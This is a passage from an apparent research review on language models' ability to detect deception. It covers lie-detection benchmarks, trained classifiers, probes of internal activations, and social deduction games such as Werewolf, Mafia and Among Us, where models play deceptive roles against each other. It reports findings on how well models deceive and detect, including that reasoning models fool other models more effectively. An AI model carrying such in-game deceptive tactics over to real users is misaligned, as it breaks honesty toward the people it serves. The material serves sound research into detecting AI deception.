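If GPT-4o mini played the Banana, the step from "scripted Banana" to "free votes" would probably raise the score a lot, because the model would start revealing its role. With a deceiver that can plan, the same step might not change the score. If the score dropped at the step before that, it would mean that thinking about their own votes distracts the detectors.

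The Apples' own plan is very simple, though, since they should always vote Apple, so Apple-Banana can't show what happens when honest players have to conceal something, as the Seer does in Werewolf. To test that, researchers could run Werewolf twice with the same models, once under the normal rules and once with a Seer whom the Werewolves cannot kill. An invulnerable Seer has no reason to hide what it knows. If the other players suspected it much less than the normal Seer, even before it announced any findings, the normal Seer's caution would be the likely reason they mistook it for a deceiver.

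## How well do models judge conversations they took no part in?

When every model judges the same fixed transcripts, one model can't outscore another just because it faced clumsier deceivers. Most tests of this kind use people's spoken or written statements, and the model has to label each one truthful or deceptive.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether researchers' theories of deception would help models judge 700 such texts from five published datasets. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all of which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. One of the seven theories was Levine's own truth-default theory, so he took no part in building the system or analysing the results.

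In every run, the prompt summarised the core principles of one theory. In half of the runs, a search program also added the six passages from that theory's main publications that best matched the text. Each text received 56 judgements (four models, seven theories, with and without passages), for a total of 39,200.

The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, so the passages didn't help. Markowitz and Levine call the runs without passages a baseline, but these still included the summary of a theory. The study therefore doesn't show how the models would do with no theory at all.

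Both figures are close to the human average of 54%, but a judge who called every text truthful would be right 59.4% of the time, because 416 of the 700 texts were truthful. No theory's average reached 59.4%.

| Theory | What it emphasises | Judged truthful | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | details that somebody could check | 32% | 39% | 78% | 55% |
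| Details and complications | a detailed, complicated story | 47% | 55% | 65% | 59% |
| Leakage | emotions that slip out, mainly in the face | 56% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Four-factor theory | arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control | 58% | 60% | 44% | 53% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | how speaker and listener react to each other | 59% | 58% | 40% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | omission, evasion and vagueness | 68% | 68% | 31% | 53% |
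| Truth-default theory | most people are honest | 88% | 89% | 13% | 58% |

### Why trust changed and accuracy hardly did

Markowitz and Levine argue that a theory gave the models a rule for what to do when evidence was lacking, but no new evidence about a text. According to the verifiability approach, honest speakers offer details that others could check and liars avoid them. Someone describing a friend offers few such details, so a model that follows this rule will judge most speakers to be liars. A model that starts from truth-default theory will judge nearly everyone honest.

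On 200 statements about friends, half of them lies, the choice of theory made little difference to accuracy. Without the passages, the verifiability approach led the models to catch 85% of the lies but recognise only 20% of the truths. Truth-default theory led them to catch 10% of the lies and recognise 92% of the truths. Because half the statements were lies, accuracy is the average of these two rates, which was 52% with the verifiability approach and 51% with truth-default theory.

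Sensitivity (d′) separates the two effects more clearly. The table below gives the lowest and highest results among the 14 combinations of theory and passages. The d′ values are approximate because they come from the four models' pooled judgements.

| Texts | Lies | Judged truthful | Correct | d′ | Correct if always "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 100 of 200 | 44–98% | 52–72% | 0.8 to 1.3 | 50% |
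| Courtroom testimony | 61 of 121 | 22–83% | 56–64% | 0.3 to 0.7 | 50% |
| Opinions about friends | 100 of 200 | 12–91% | 50–54% | 0.0 to 0.2 | 50% |
| Denials of cheating, interviewee's words only | 18 of 112 | 20–85% | 29–74% | −0.3 to 0.1 | 84% |
| Denials of cheating, full interviews | 5 of 67 | 30–71% | 36–71% | 0.2 to 1.0 | 93% |

Sensitivity (d′) depended far more on the kind of text than on the theory. This weakens Markowitz and Levine's suggestion that theories about words suit written text better than theories about faces. On hotel reviews without passages, the models were right 72% of the time with the verifiability approach and 63% with the leakage theory, which is largely about facial expressions, but d′ was about 1.2 in both cases. The leakage theory had made the models label too many reviews genuine, so they recognised 96% of the genuine reviews and caught 30% of the fakes.

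In the denials of cheating, students told an interviewer that they hadn't cheated in a trivia game. When the models read only the students' words, their sensitivity was about zero. Their accuracy still ranged from 29% to 74%, because most of the students were honest and some theories led the models to answer "truthful" more often than others.

The full interviews also included the interviewer's questions. Markowitz and Levine point out that interpersonal deception theory, which concerns interaction, did better here than on the one-sided transcripts (43% against 32% without passages). However, the verifiability approach, which doesn't specifically concern interaction, improved more, from 32% to 54%. Only five of the 67 students in the full interviews were lying, which is too few to show whether including both sides helps, even though the models judged each liar 56 times.

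Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge a speaker truthful. Since most of the texts were truthful, this bias probably accounts for some of its lead. GPT-4o and Llama 3 didn't differ significantly in accuracy or bias.

### What makes a model suspicious

The subject of a conversation can also affect whether a model leans towards "truth" or "lie". Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes 12 earlier experiments in which Markowitz and Levine had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge video or sound recordings of people. The model played various characters, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but the choice of character made little difference. It leaned towards "lie" when people answered questions about cheating and towards "truth" when they talked about friends.

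In one experiment, it caught 85.8% of the lies but recognised only 19.5% of the truths. Higley concludes that AI is much less accurate than humans. But these rates give

d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.805) ≈ 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21

which is very close to Bond and DePaulo's human average of 0.24. The model could tell lies from truths about as well as people can. It was just far more suspicious, which costs a lot of accuracy when most speakers are honest.

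The 2026 transcripts show the same pattern without pictures or sound. With the leakage, four-factor and interpersonal theories, the models called 60–73% of the statements about friends truthful, but only 22–35% of the one-sided denials of cheating. The models apparently take a denial as a sign of guilt, although 94 of the 112 students who denied cheating were telling the truth.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, may be less likely than other models to judge a text truthful. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three ordinary models from the same companies. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts. The reasoning models judged 59.3% of the reviews truthful, and the ordinary models 71.0%.

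Two reasoning models were clear exceptions. DeepSeek's R1 was more trusting than its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, under all three prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Barkett and colleagues tested but left out of the averages, caught between 7% and 32% of the fake reviews, depending on the prompt.

Less truth bias doesn't necessarily mean more skill, either. Averaged over the three prompts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 69.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was right 57.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the genuine reviews and 16% of the fakes, while o3 recognised 74% and 65%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1, so o3's advantage could come entirely from a better-placed threshold. The d′ for GPT-4.1 is rough, however, because the model labelled only about 2% of genuine reviews as fake. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model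 examine a statement more analytically, but these results don't require that explanation.

One sentence in the prompt can also move the threshold. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock, in which older models called 99% of statements truthful when the prompt was neutral. When the prompt stated that half were deceptive, the models called 67% truthful and caught 45% of the lies instead of 1%. The rules of a social deduction game contain much the same information, so a model's truth bias under a neutral prompt poorly predicts how trusting it will be in a game.

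### Courtroom testimony

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using the same 121 clips of courtroom testimony as Markowitz and Levine. GPT-4o judged transcripts of the clips correctly 79.6% of the time when the prompt included the labelled clips most similar to the one being judged. Its accuracy was 71.7% with labelled clips chosen at random and 67.6% with no examples.

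A clip counts as deceptive if the court found the defendant guilty, and as truthful if the defendant was acquitted or later exonerated. A verdict is a weak guide to whether a particular statement is a lie. In one clip labelled deceptive, the speaker apologises to a man's relatives and says "I'm truly sorry for that". A guilty person can be sincerely sorry, and it is hard to see what else in the clip could be false.

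Labels that were wrong at random would lower the score, because even a perfect lie detector would disagree with them. Wrong labels can raise the score only if something besides deception correlates with the verdict. People whose convictions were overturned might talk about different things from people who were rightly convicted. GPT-4o might also match the verdict in a well-known trial because its training data included the outcome.

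The similar examples could also have helped GPT-4o choose the right label without detecting deception. Some speakers appear in several clips, and Miah and colleagues don't describe keeping each speaker's clips together when they divided the data. The clips most similar to a piece of testimony may therefore come from the same person or trial, often with the same verdict. Just copying the majority label wouldn't have helped GPT-4o, since only about five of the ten most similar clips had the right one. But it could have copied the label from the one or two clips by the same speaker.

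Choosing examples only from other trials would test this. For now, 67.6% is the better estimate of how well GPT-4o does with testimony alone. That figure comes from 121 clips, so its margin of error is about eight points. It also measures agreement with verdicts, which isn't quite the same as detecting lies.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were eight to ten points less accurate at judging the testimony when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict than when they gave the verdict first and explained it afterwards.

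### How trained classifiers reach 74%

Programs that detect lies in text usually do much better than 54%. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports from 25 years of research and combines 3,653 results. The average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an even mix of lies and truths. Most of these programs are classifiers, which researchers train on texts labelled truthful or deceptive and then test on other texts.

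A classifier has a large advantage over a prompted model because it is trained on many labelled examples, usually from the same dataset as the test, and can learn anything that separates truthful texts from deceptive ones. A model that gets only a prompt and one text has to rely on general ideas about how liars talk. It also has to estimate how much evidence is enough to label a text deceptive, whereas the classifier's threshold is set in training.

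Miah and colleagues' results show what training does for the same model on the same kind of text:

| | Hotel reviews | Courtroom testimony | Opinions about friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 92% | 70% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt only | 49% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after training | 90% | 75% | 67% |

Training added about 40 points on hotel reviews but only 7 to 15 on the other two datasets, probably because researchers took the genuine hotel reviews from travel sites such as TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fakes. A classifier can therefore learn to distinguish paid workers from travellers without learning anything about deception. The fakes do resemble each other. Miah and colleagues found that about seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake one were also fake.

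This matters for the average of 74.4% because a quarter of the 289 reports used these hotel reviews. Loconte and colleagues warn that the difference in origin may have inflated the results. It may also have helped the prompted models, which had a d′ of about 1 on hotel reviews and much less on most other texts. The reviews have also been available since 2011, so the models may have seen them during training, perhaps with their labels.

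A classifier that had learned to recognise deception in general should work on new kinds of text. When researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average, and some classifiers did no better than chance. For instance, one that could detect false opinions failed to detect false statements of intention. Researchers ran such tests on only 24% of the classifiers in the review.

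After adjusting for differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues found large language models 1.2 points less accurate than traditional statistical methods, and smaller language models trained for the task 3.5 points more accurate. They suggest that the large models did worse because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. The gap is tiny compared with the one in the table above, but only 12 reports contributed results for large language models, and the adjustment can't fully correct for differences between the datasets the studies used.

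The review also grades studies by the quality of their ground truth:

| Level of ground truth | How researchers decide what is deceptive | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | they can check the statement, such as a description of an object or video | 12.5% |
| Clear but not verifiable | they asked people to lie or be honest, and assume that they complied | 38.1% |
| Directly inferred | they use a plausible substitute, such as a court's decision | 26.0%, with the level below |
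| Indirectly inferred | they use an unreliable substitute, such as readers' impressions | |

Accuracy was 5.7 points higher in studies that only assigned people to lie than in studies that could verify the statements, and 5.2 points lower in studies that inferred the lies directly. Loconte and colleagues suspect that instructions to lie produce unusually clear differences, while wrong labels make the differences harder to detect. These estimates are shaky. The same analysis predicts an accuracy of 13% for indirectly inferred lies, far worse than guessing, because nearly all of those studies used naturally occurring online text and the analysis can't separate the effect of the text type from that of how the lies were identified.

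### Transcripts of games

In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) ran an early test of language models on recorded games. They transcribed 150 rounds of an American television show from the 1950s, in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and four panellists questioned them. The real person had to answer truthfully, and the two impostors could lie. GPT-4 identified the real person in 34.7% of rounds, compared with the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

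The model did a little better when Hazra and Majumder led it through the conversation step by step. It had to compare each answer with a sworn statement of facts about the real person, then look for ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths. This raised its score to 39.3%, or 59 of 150 rounds. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The panellists, who could also see and hear the contestants, averaged 41.3%.

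The show was a hard test because all three contestants earned money for every wrong vote. So the real person had a reason to seem like an impostor, and could do so with half-truths.

The roles were clearer in Kao's Mafia games, where GPT-4 Turbo had to name two suspects. It named at least one correctly in 58.6% of the transcripts of games between people and 52.3% of those between copies of GPT-4o. Random guessing would have done so in 40.3% and 37.8%, respectively.

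There were only 28 human games and 35 model games, and Kao took as many as four overlapping transcripts from each, ending after the first day, the second day and so on. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, a gap as large as the one between 58.6% and 52.3% would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o deceives better than people do.

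| Transcript stops after | Human games | Model games | Chance in model games, ignoring night victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 13 of 28 (46%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 16 of 28 (57%) | 18 of 35 (51%) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 52% |

Kao describes the gap between human and model games as consistent across days, but it reverses on day 4, which has very few games.

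The last column corrects a problem with Kao's baseline, which allows a random guesser to name players whom the mafia has already killed. The mafia never kills its own members, so any detector that knows the rules can exclude these victims. With n players left to choose from, two of them mafiosi, the chance of naming at least one is

1 − [(n − 2)(n − 3)] / [n(n − 1)]

Random guessing would succeed 38% of the time with ten players, and 46% after two nights, when two victims are out of the game. GPT-4 Turbo still did well above that on day 3, but by then it could also use three days of votes. After day 1, when the transcripts contained little besides talk, its results in both kinds of game were consistent with guessing.

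The model games were also much longer than the human ones. The copies of GPT-4o sent an average of 269 messages per game, of 110 words each, or about 29,500 words in total. The people sent an average of 73 messages of six words each, or about 430 words. GPT-4 Turbo therefore had nearly 70 times as much text to search for clues in the model games, but the extra length also made it easier to lose track of those clues.

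Kao concluded that the long transcripts had not overwhelmed the detector, because accuracy rose as the transcripts got longer. But each extra day also added votes and deaths, which could have raised accuracy even if the added length was lowering it. Limiting the copies of GPT-4o to short messages, and to about as many as the people sent, would make the two sets of games much easier to compare.

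## Which features of wording distinguish deceivers, and do models respond to them?

A classifier can score well without learning anything about lying. To know whether it would work on new speakers, we need to know which cues deceivers leave in their wording and which cues the classifier uses.

### Verbal cues in people

Most behavioural cues to deception are very weak. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 88 verbal and nonverbal cues, in which the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was d = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages. At that size the groups overlap by 96%, and a judge who relied on one such cue would be right 52% of the time (Φ(0.10/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function).

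Level of detail is one of the better cues. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) write in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* that the total number of details is the most diagnostic of the commonly studied verbal cues, and that truth-tellers typically give more details. Loconte and colleagues report that judging by verifiable details alone is 59.7% accurate (d ≈ 0.49), compared with 55.2% for single cues that a program measures by counting words from a dictionary.

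Combining weak cues improves accuracy only slowly. If cues are independent, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values, so ten cues with a d of 0.10 each give a combined d of only 0.32, or 56% accuracy. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that a good combination of cues could in theory reach 68%. That would take about 86 independent cues of the median size, or four as strong as verifiable detail.

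This may be why people do better when they ignore most cues. In two of the nine studies by Verschuere and colleagues, 338 people read true and false alibis. Some used any cue they liked to rate the alibis' honesty on a scale from −100 to +100, and gave the true alibis an average of 27 and the false ones 25. Others rated only how detailed each alibi was, and gave the true ones an average of 37 and the false ones 15.

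Verschuere and colleagues then averaged different people's ratings of each alibi and applied a cut-off taken from one study to the other. The average detail ratings classified 65–67% of the alibis correctly, and the average honesty ratings 50–52%. Two later studies measured each person's accuracy instead. People who used only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, while those who had to weigh several cues, including detail, were right 54% and 59% of the time.

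When people rate how much detail a speaker gives, researchers choose the cut-off below which it counts as suspicious. Markowitz and Levine's theory-guided prompts left this cut-off to the models, and mainly changed how readily they labeled speakers deceptive. Asking a model only to rate detail, and setting the cut-off separately, might work better.

Detail probably helps less in a talk-only game, though, because a Parsnip has no past event to describe and a language model can invent details easily. Even among people, the evidence comes mostly from complete fabrications, which about 64% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed studied. Most lies in real life are mixed with truth, and someone who describes a real evening but changes one fact can supply nearly as many details as an honest person.

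### How wolves talk in Chinese Werewolf

*Tells of a Lying Machine* looks for cues to deception in the wording of 5,404 public messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, played by 12 language models. Each game has 12 players. The honest side consists of four ordinary villagers, a Seer, a witch with one healing potion and one poison, a guard who protects people at night, and a hunter who can shoot someone when he dies. They play against three ordinary wolves and a wolf king, who can also shoot someone when he dies.

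The researchers compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 messages) with ordinary villagers (1,791 messages), because special roles affect what players say. A Seer, for example, has inspections to report, so comparing all the wolves with all the honest players would partly have measured differences between roles. The researchers left out the wolf king because he often pretends to have a special role and so talks like a player who has one.

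Wolves still differ from other players in knowing who their teammates are and in having a different goal, and nobody checked which messages were false. The results therefore describe how wolves talk, which may not be true of liars in general.

The researchers counted words from 12 categories and adjusted for message length and for which model was speaking. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. These are averages across messages, so they don't show that individual wolves contradicted themselves. The differences are tiny. Wolves had 0.074 more certainty matches per 100 words, or about one extra match in 1,350 words. A single message was far shorter than that, because the platform cut messages off at 240 characters.

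Wolves also referred to other players more often than villagers did, and used fewer aggressive words. This is a little surprising, since hasty accusations seemed to give the Parsnips away in Carrot-Parsnip, but Werewolf players have more evidence to base an accusation on.

Emotional intensity seemed to be the clearest sign of a deceiver, but the effect came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). A random wolf message scored higher on emotional intensity than a random villager message about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Removing *tai* from the dictionary reduced the difference between wolves and villagers from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words, while removing any other word hardly changed it.

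The word *tai* doesn't always express emotion. One wolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence. Wolves in these games did say *tai* more often, so a detector could use it as a cue, but this doesn't show that wolves sounded more emotional.

Three people who knew the game also rated 392 of the messages without seeing the players' roles. The table shows the differences after the same adjustments.

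| What the raters scored, from 0 to 3 | Wolves minus villagers | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation, or defending oneself at excessive length | +0.42 | yes |
| Displays of trustworthiness | +0.32 | yes |
| Focus on oneself | +0.26 | yes |
| Emotional emphasis | +0.19 | yes |
| Appeals to loyalty in place of evidence | +0.08 | no |
| Confident claims with little basis | −0.05 | no |

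The raters found wolves slightly more emotional, but their emotion scores barely correlated with the dictionary's (0.16). They saw no more unfounded confidence in wolves, although wolves used more certainty words. Counting words doesn't show whether a confident claim is well founded.

The raters agreed closely with each other, so carelessness isn't a concern, but the choice of scales is. The researchers kept most of these scales because language models' ratings on them had already differed between wolves and villagers in an earlier sample of messages from these games. Scales chosen this way will tend to show larger differences than they would in new games.

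An experiment with prompts supports some of these findings. The researchers took 200 points in the games where a villager was about to speak and had six models write the next message. One prompt told the model it was an ordinary villager, and another told it that it was a wolf who wanted to speak like a villager. With the conversation held constant, the wolf prompt produced 0.164 more certainty matches per 100 words, and also more uncertainty. It also produced more emotional intensity, but not after the researchers again removed *tai*. The wolf prompt changed both the player's identity and the instructions about how to speak, so either could explain the differences.

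### Guessing the side from one message

Five models then judged single messages, half from ordinary wolves and half from ordinary villagers. For each message, the judge also saw two labelled examples from each side, written by the same model in other games. GPT-oss was right 60.8% of the time, DeepSeek 61.9%, Kimi 66.7%, Qwen 68.8% and GLM 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is well above the 54% that people average when judging strangers, but the task was different. The prompt named the speaker and asked which side's examples the message resembled more, so a judge could match the message to that model's habits as a wolf without considering whether anyone was lying. A player meeting a model for the first time has no such examples. Without them, the judges' accuracy was between 52.9% and 60.8%.

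For GPT-oss, the published rates are detailed enough to calculate sensitivity (d′):

| Examples per side | Wolves recognised | Villagers called wolves | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 54.6% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 41% | 20% | 60.8% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 40% | 14% | 62.9% | 0.82 |

The first two examples mainly made GPT-oss more likely to call someone a wolf. Its d′ rose only slightly, and with 240 messages from each side, even the rise to 0.82 could be due to chance. We can't tell whether the same is true of Qwen, whose accuracy rose much more, from 52.9% to 68.8%.

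The restriction to ordinary roles may also have made the task easier in one respect. The researchers removed the real Seers' messages but kept those of ordinary wolves, who sometimes falsely claim to be the Seer. A message claiming to be the Seer therefore very probably came from a wolf, whereas in an actual game it could just as well come from the real Seer.

### Why an accurate classifier may not detect deception

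The researchers also trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters. It distinguished the wolves' side, including the wolf king, from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. This doesn't show that it detected lying, because the same kind of classifier, trained to distinguish the Seer, witch, hunter and guard from ordinary villagers, was 89.8% accurate even though all of these players are on the honest side. Both comparisons had nearly equal numbers of messages in each group, so guessing would score about 50%.

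A classifier can thus separate two roles very accurately even when neither has the job of deceiving. The 88.1% could also come from differences between the roles, such as what each knows and has to talk about. Both figures are probably too high because the researchers split the data by message instead of by game, so the classifier could learn a game's details from some messages and recognise them in others.

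Such a classifier may also learn patterns specific to one model. The researchers trained another classifier on the words one model used when playing wolves and villagers, then tested it on the other models. It was right only 52.7% of the time, close to guessing.

People and models can make the same mistake as the classifier. In WOLF, for example, listeners suspected Seers and Doctors who held back information. A simple test is to give a detector messages from honest players with special roles and count how many of these players it labels as wolves. If it labels Seers as wolves as often as it does actual wolves, it is detecting unusual roles rather than deception.

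### Whether models use the cues they mention

None of this shows which cues the five judges relied on. The one hint comes from an earlier test that included the wolf king, where the wolves GPT-oss mistook for honest players used more aggressive words than the wolves it caught. Villagers were the more aggressive side, so GPT-oss may have been treating aggression as a sign of honesty. But aggressive messages could differ from others in many ways, and GPT-oss may have responded to one of those differences instead.

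Suppose Ben is a wolf who defends himself at excessive length. An overlong defence is a cue present in the game if wolves give one more often than villagers do. A model cites the cue if it gives Ben's long defence as a reason for suspecting him, and uses the cue if it would have judged him differently without the long defence. The cues a model cites can differ from those it uses, and it can use cues that have nothing to do with deception.

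A model's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of which features it used. *Hidden in Plain Sight* had models give a verdict first and then justify it, so the written justification can't have influenced the verdict. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) sorts the reasons a model gave when it misclassified deceptive texts as truthful, and an honest tone, expressions of emotion, and consistency were among the most common. These features may have caused the errors, or they may just be plausible reasons to give for any text already judged truthful.

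Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judge 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated genuine from fake reviews with a d′ of about 2.5 to 3.0. The models' own answers had a d′ between 0 and 0.86. So the models encoded information that distinguished the reviews but used little of it in their answers.

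The probes learned from labelled reviews, and a classifier that only counted words did almost as well (d′ = 2.44). Both may have learned to tell paid writers from hotel guests, so the probes' results don't show that the models had detected which reviewers were lying.

Laubrock also compared four models' answers with 15 features of the reviews. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, all four tended to judge long, detailed reviews truthful, but in this dataset that cue had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). The best single cue was first-person pronouns such as "I", which were more common in the fakes (a correlation of −0.33 with truthfulness), and the models did not use it. Detail doesn't help when liars have been paid to write convincing reviews, though it may be the best-supported cue in research on people.

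Laubrock used the lens model, a framework from psychology that separates the value of the cues from the way a judge weighs them:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + remainder

Here rₐ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, Rₛ how consistently the judge follows them, and G how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the truth. The remainder covers agreement with the truth that the cues don't explain. For the hotel reviews, Rₑ was 0.56. The later training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 for Gemma 3 4B, so the 15 cues could contribute at most 0.26 × 0.56 ≈ 0.15 to its correlation with the truth. For Qwen3 8B, G rose from 0.17 to 0.53.

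People also have strong ideas about how liars behave. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses based on the lens model, found that people are more likely to judge speakers deceptive when they seem incompetent (a correlation of 0.59).

These are all correlations, and long reviews differ from short ones in more than length. Laubrock also pushed the models' internal states directly along the direction that separated genuine from fake reviews. In four such tests, this changed their answers no more than pushing along comparison directions did. This is consistent with the models not using this information, but the tests don't show which words in a review influence them.

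### Editing one cue at a time

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a cue is to change only that cue and see whether the verdict changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which models judged the quality of paired answers and researchers swapped the labels giving each answer's date or source. The models favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as human over those attributed to a language model.

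*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses two measures that would also suit studies of deception detection. The verdict shift rate is the share of judgements that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgement rate is how often the judge mentions the label in its explanation. If the shift rate is high and the acknowledgement rate is low, the judge is using a cue that it doesn't mention.

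A manner of speaking is harder to vary in a test than a label because it is part of the message. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) solves this problem for sound by using two recordings of the same words in different tones of voice. The appropriate reply depends on the tone, so a judge that attends only to the words can't get both right.

None of these experiments is about deception, but a similar one could test whether models use overcompensation. Researchers would take 200 messages from Werewolf, half from wolves and half from villagers, in which the speaker defends himself at excessive length. An editor would write two new versions of each:

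- one that replaces the excess defence with neutral remarks of the same length, and keeps every claim and accusation
- one that rewords about as much of the message but leaves the excess defence in place

The model would judge each version in a separate conversation and explain its verdict. Comparing the two new versions isolates the effect of the cue, because the same editor produced both.

Suppose 30 messages get the verdict "wolf" with the excess defence and "villager" without it, while 10 change in the opposite direction. If the cue made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The model would then be using the cue, or something else the editor removed with it. People who don't know the study's purpose should check that the two versions differ only in how defensive they sound.

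Researchers could then check whether the model's explanations cite the features that affect its verdicts. They could count how often the model mentioned the long defence in the 30 cases where removing that defence led it to clear the speaker. Across all cases where the model gave the long defence as its reason for choosing "wolf", they should also count how often the verdict stayed the same without it. If the verdict usually stayed the same, the stated reason had little effect on it.

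Using the cue wouldn't necessarily make the model a better detector. If removing the excess defence led the model to clear wolves and villagers equally often, it would be reacting to defensiveness regardless of the player's role. That would help in a game where wolves are more defensive, as the human raters found, but would lead the model to falsely accuse honest players in a game where they have more to explain.

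## Do stronger models, or better deceivers, detect deception better?

Players who deceive well might also be good at detecting deception, since they presumably know what gives deceivers away. Stronger models might be better at both. But if models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting, each generation will be harder to catch than the last.

### Five models in Carrot-Parsnip

In the Carrot-Parsnip tournament, the five models' wins as the Carrots and as the Parsnip have a correlation of about 0.2, once the table's headings are swapped. Grok was by far the best detector but an ordinary deceiver. Bicuspid Valve therefore suggests that it may be possible to train models that are much better at detecting deception than at deceiving.

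Five models are far too few to show whether better deceivers detect deception better. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. With five, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.83 to 0.92. Leaving out Grok raises the correlation to 0.99, and using ranks instead of wins raises it to 0.76. The models also barely differed as deceivers. They won between 25 and 38 of their 50 games as the Parsnip, and luck alone would produce a spread that wide about one time in ten.

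Agarwal and colleagues list several earlier games in which models lied convincingly but were bad at spotting lies. When models play only against each other, these are hardly two separate findings, because every lie that works is also a lie the listener failed to spot. To compare the two skills, we need to know how each model ranks against the others in each role.

### Ratings from Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) rated 18 models from April 2025 separately as crewmates and as impostors. Its version of the game has five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until time runs out.

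The ratings use the Elo system from chess, and every model starts at 1,500 in each role. If an impostor is rated Rᵢ and the crewmates' average rating is R꜀, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For example, an impostor rated 1,600 has a 64% chance of winning (E = 0.64) against crewmates who average 1,500. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

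Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models, but smaller and non-reasoning models did about as well when playing crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, are much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In 400 further games between Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama won more often as the impostors and Phi-4 won more often as the crewmates.

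However, these ratings measure more than deception and detection. An impostor can win by killing efficiently, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without suspecting anyone.

Team size could also explain part of the result. In the main experiment, each team could contain several different models. If the outcome depends on the average skill of each side, replacing one of the two impostors with a better player changes the outcome 2.5 times as much as making the same improvement to one of the five crewmates. The crewmate ratings would then be closer together than the impostor ratings, even if the models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving.

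The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it compares finished models that may differ in size, age and much else.

### Asking players what they believe

To avoid relying on wins, Mirakhor asked the players before and after each meeting how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. A crewmate's detection score is 1 minus the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. An impostor's deception score is how much the crewmates' suspicion of it falls during a meeting.

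With these measures, the pattern was nearly the opposite. When open-weight models played against copies of themselves, the average detection score was 0.80 for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion. But the small models' suspicion of the impostors rose by about 5 percentage points per meeting, and the large models' by about 10. Across all 21 models, the correlation between detection and deception was −0.75.

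Three of the models played both with and without reasoning, which makes for a cleaner comparison than one between unrelated models:

| Model | Detection score, without → with reasoning | Rise in suspicion of the impostor, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | 3.4 → 11.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | 7.8 → 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | 3.7 → 5.6 points |

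Reasoning improved all three detection scores, while the impostors came under more suspicion. The negative correlation between detection and deception is partly a result of self-play, because a model that detects better also makes its own impostors look like worse deceivers. Mirakhor's games between different models are better evidence, and in them larger open-weight models were still better at detecting deception and no better at deceiving.

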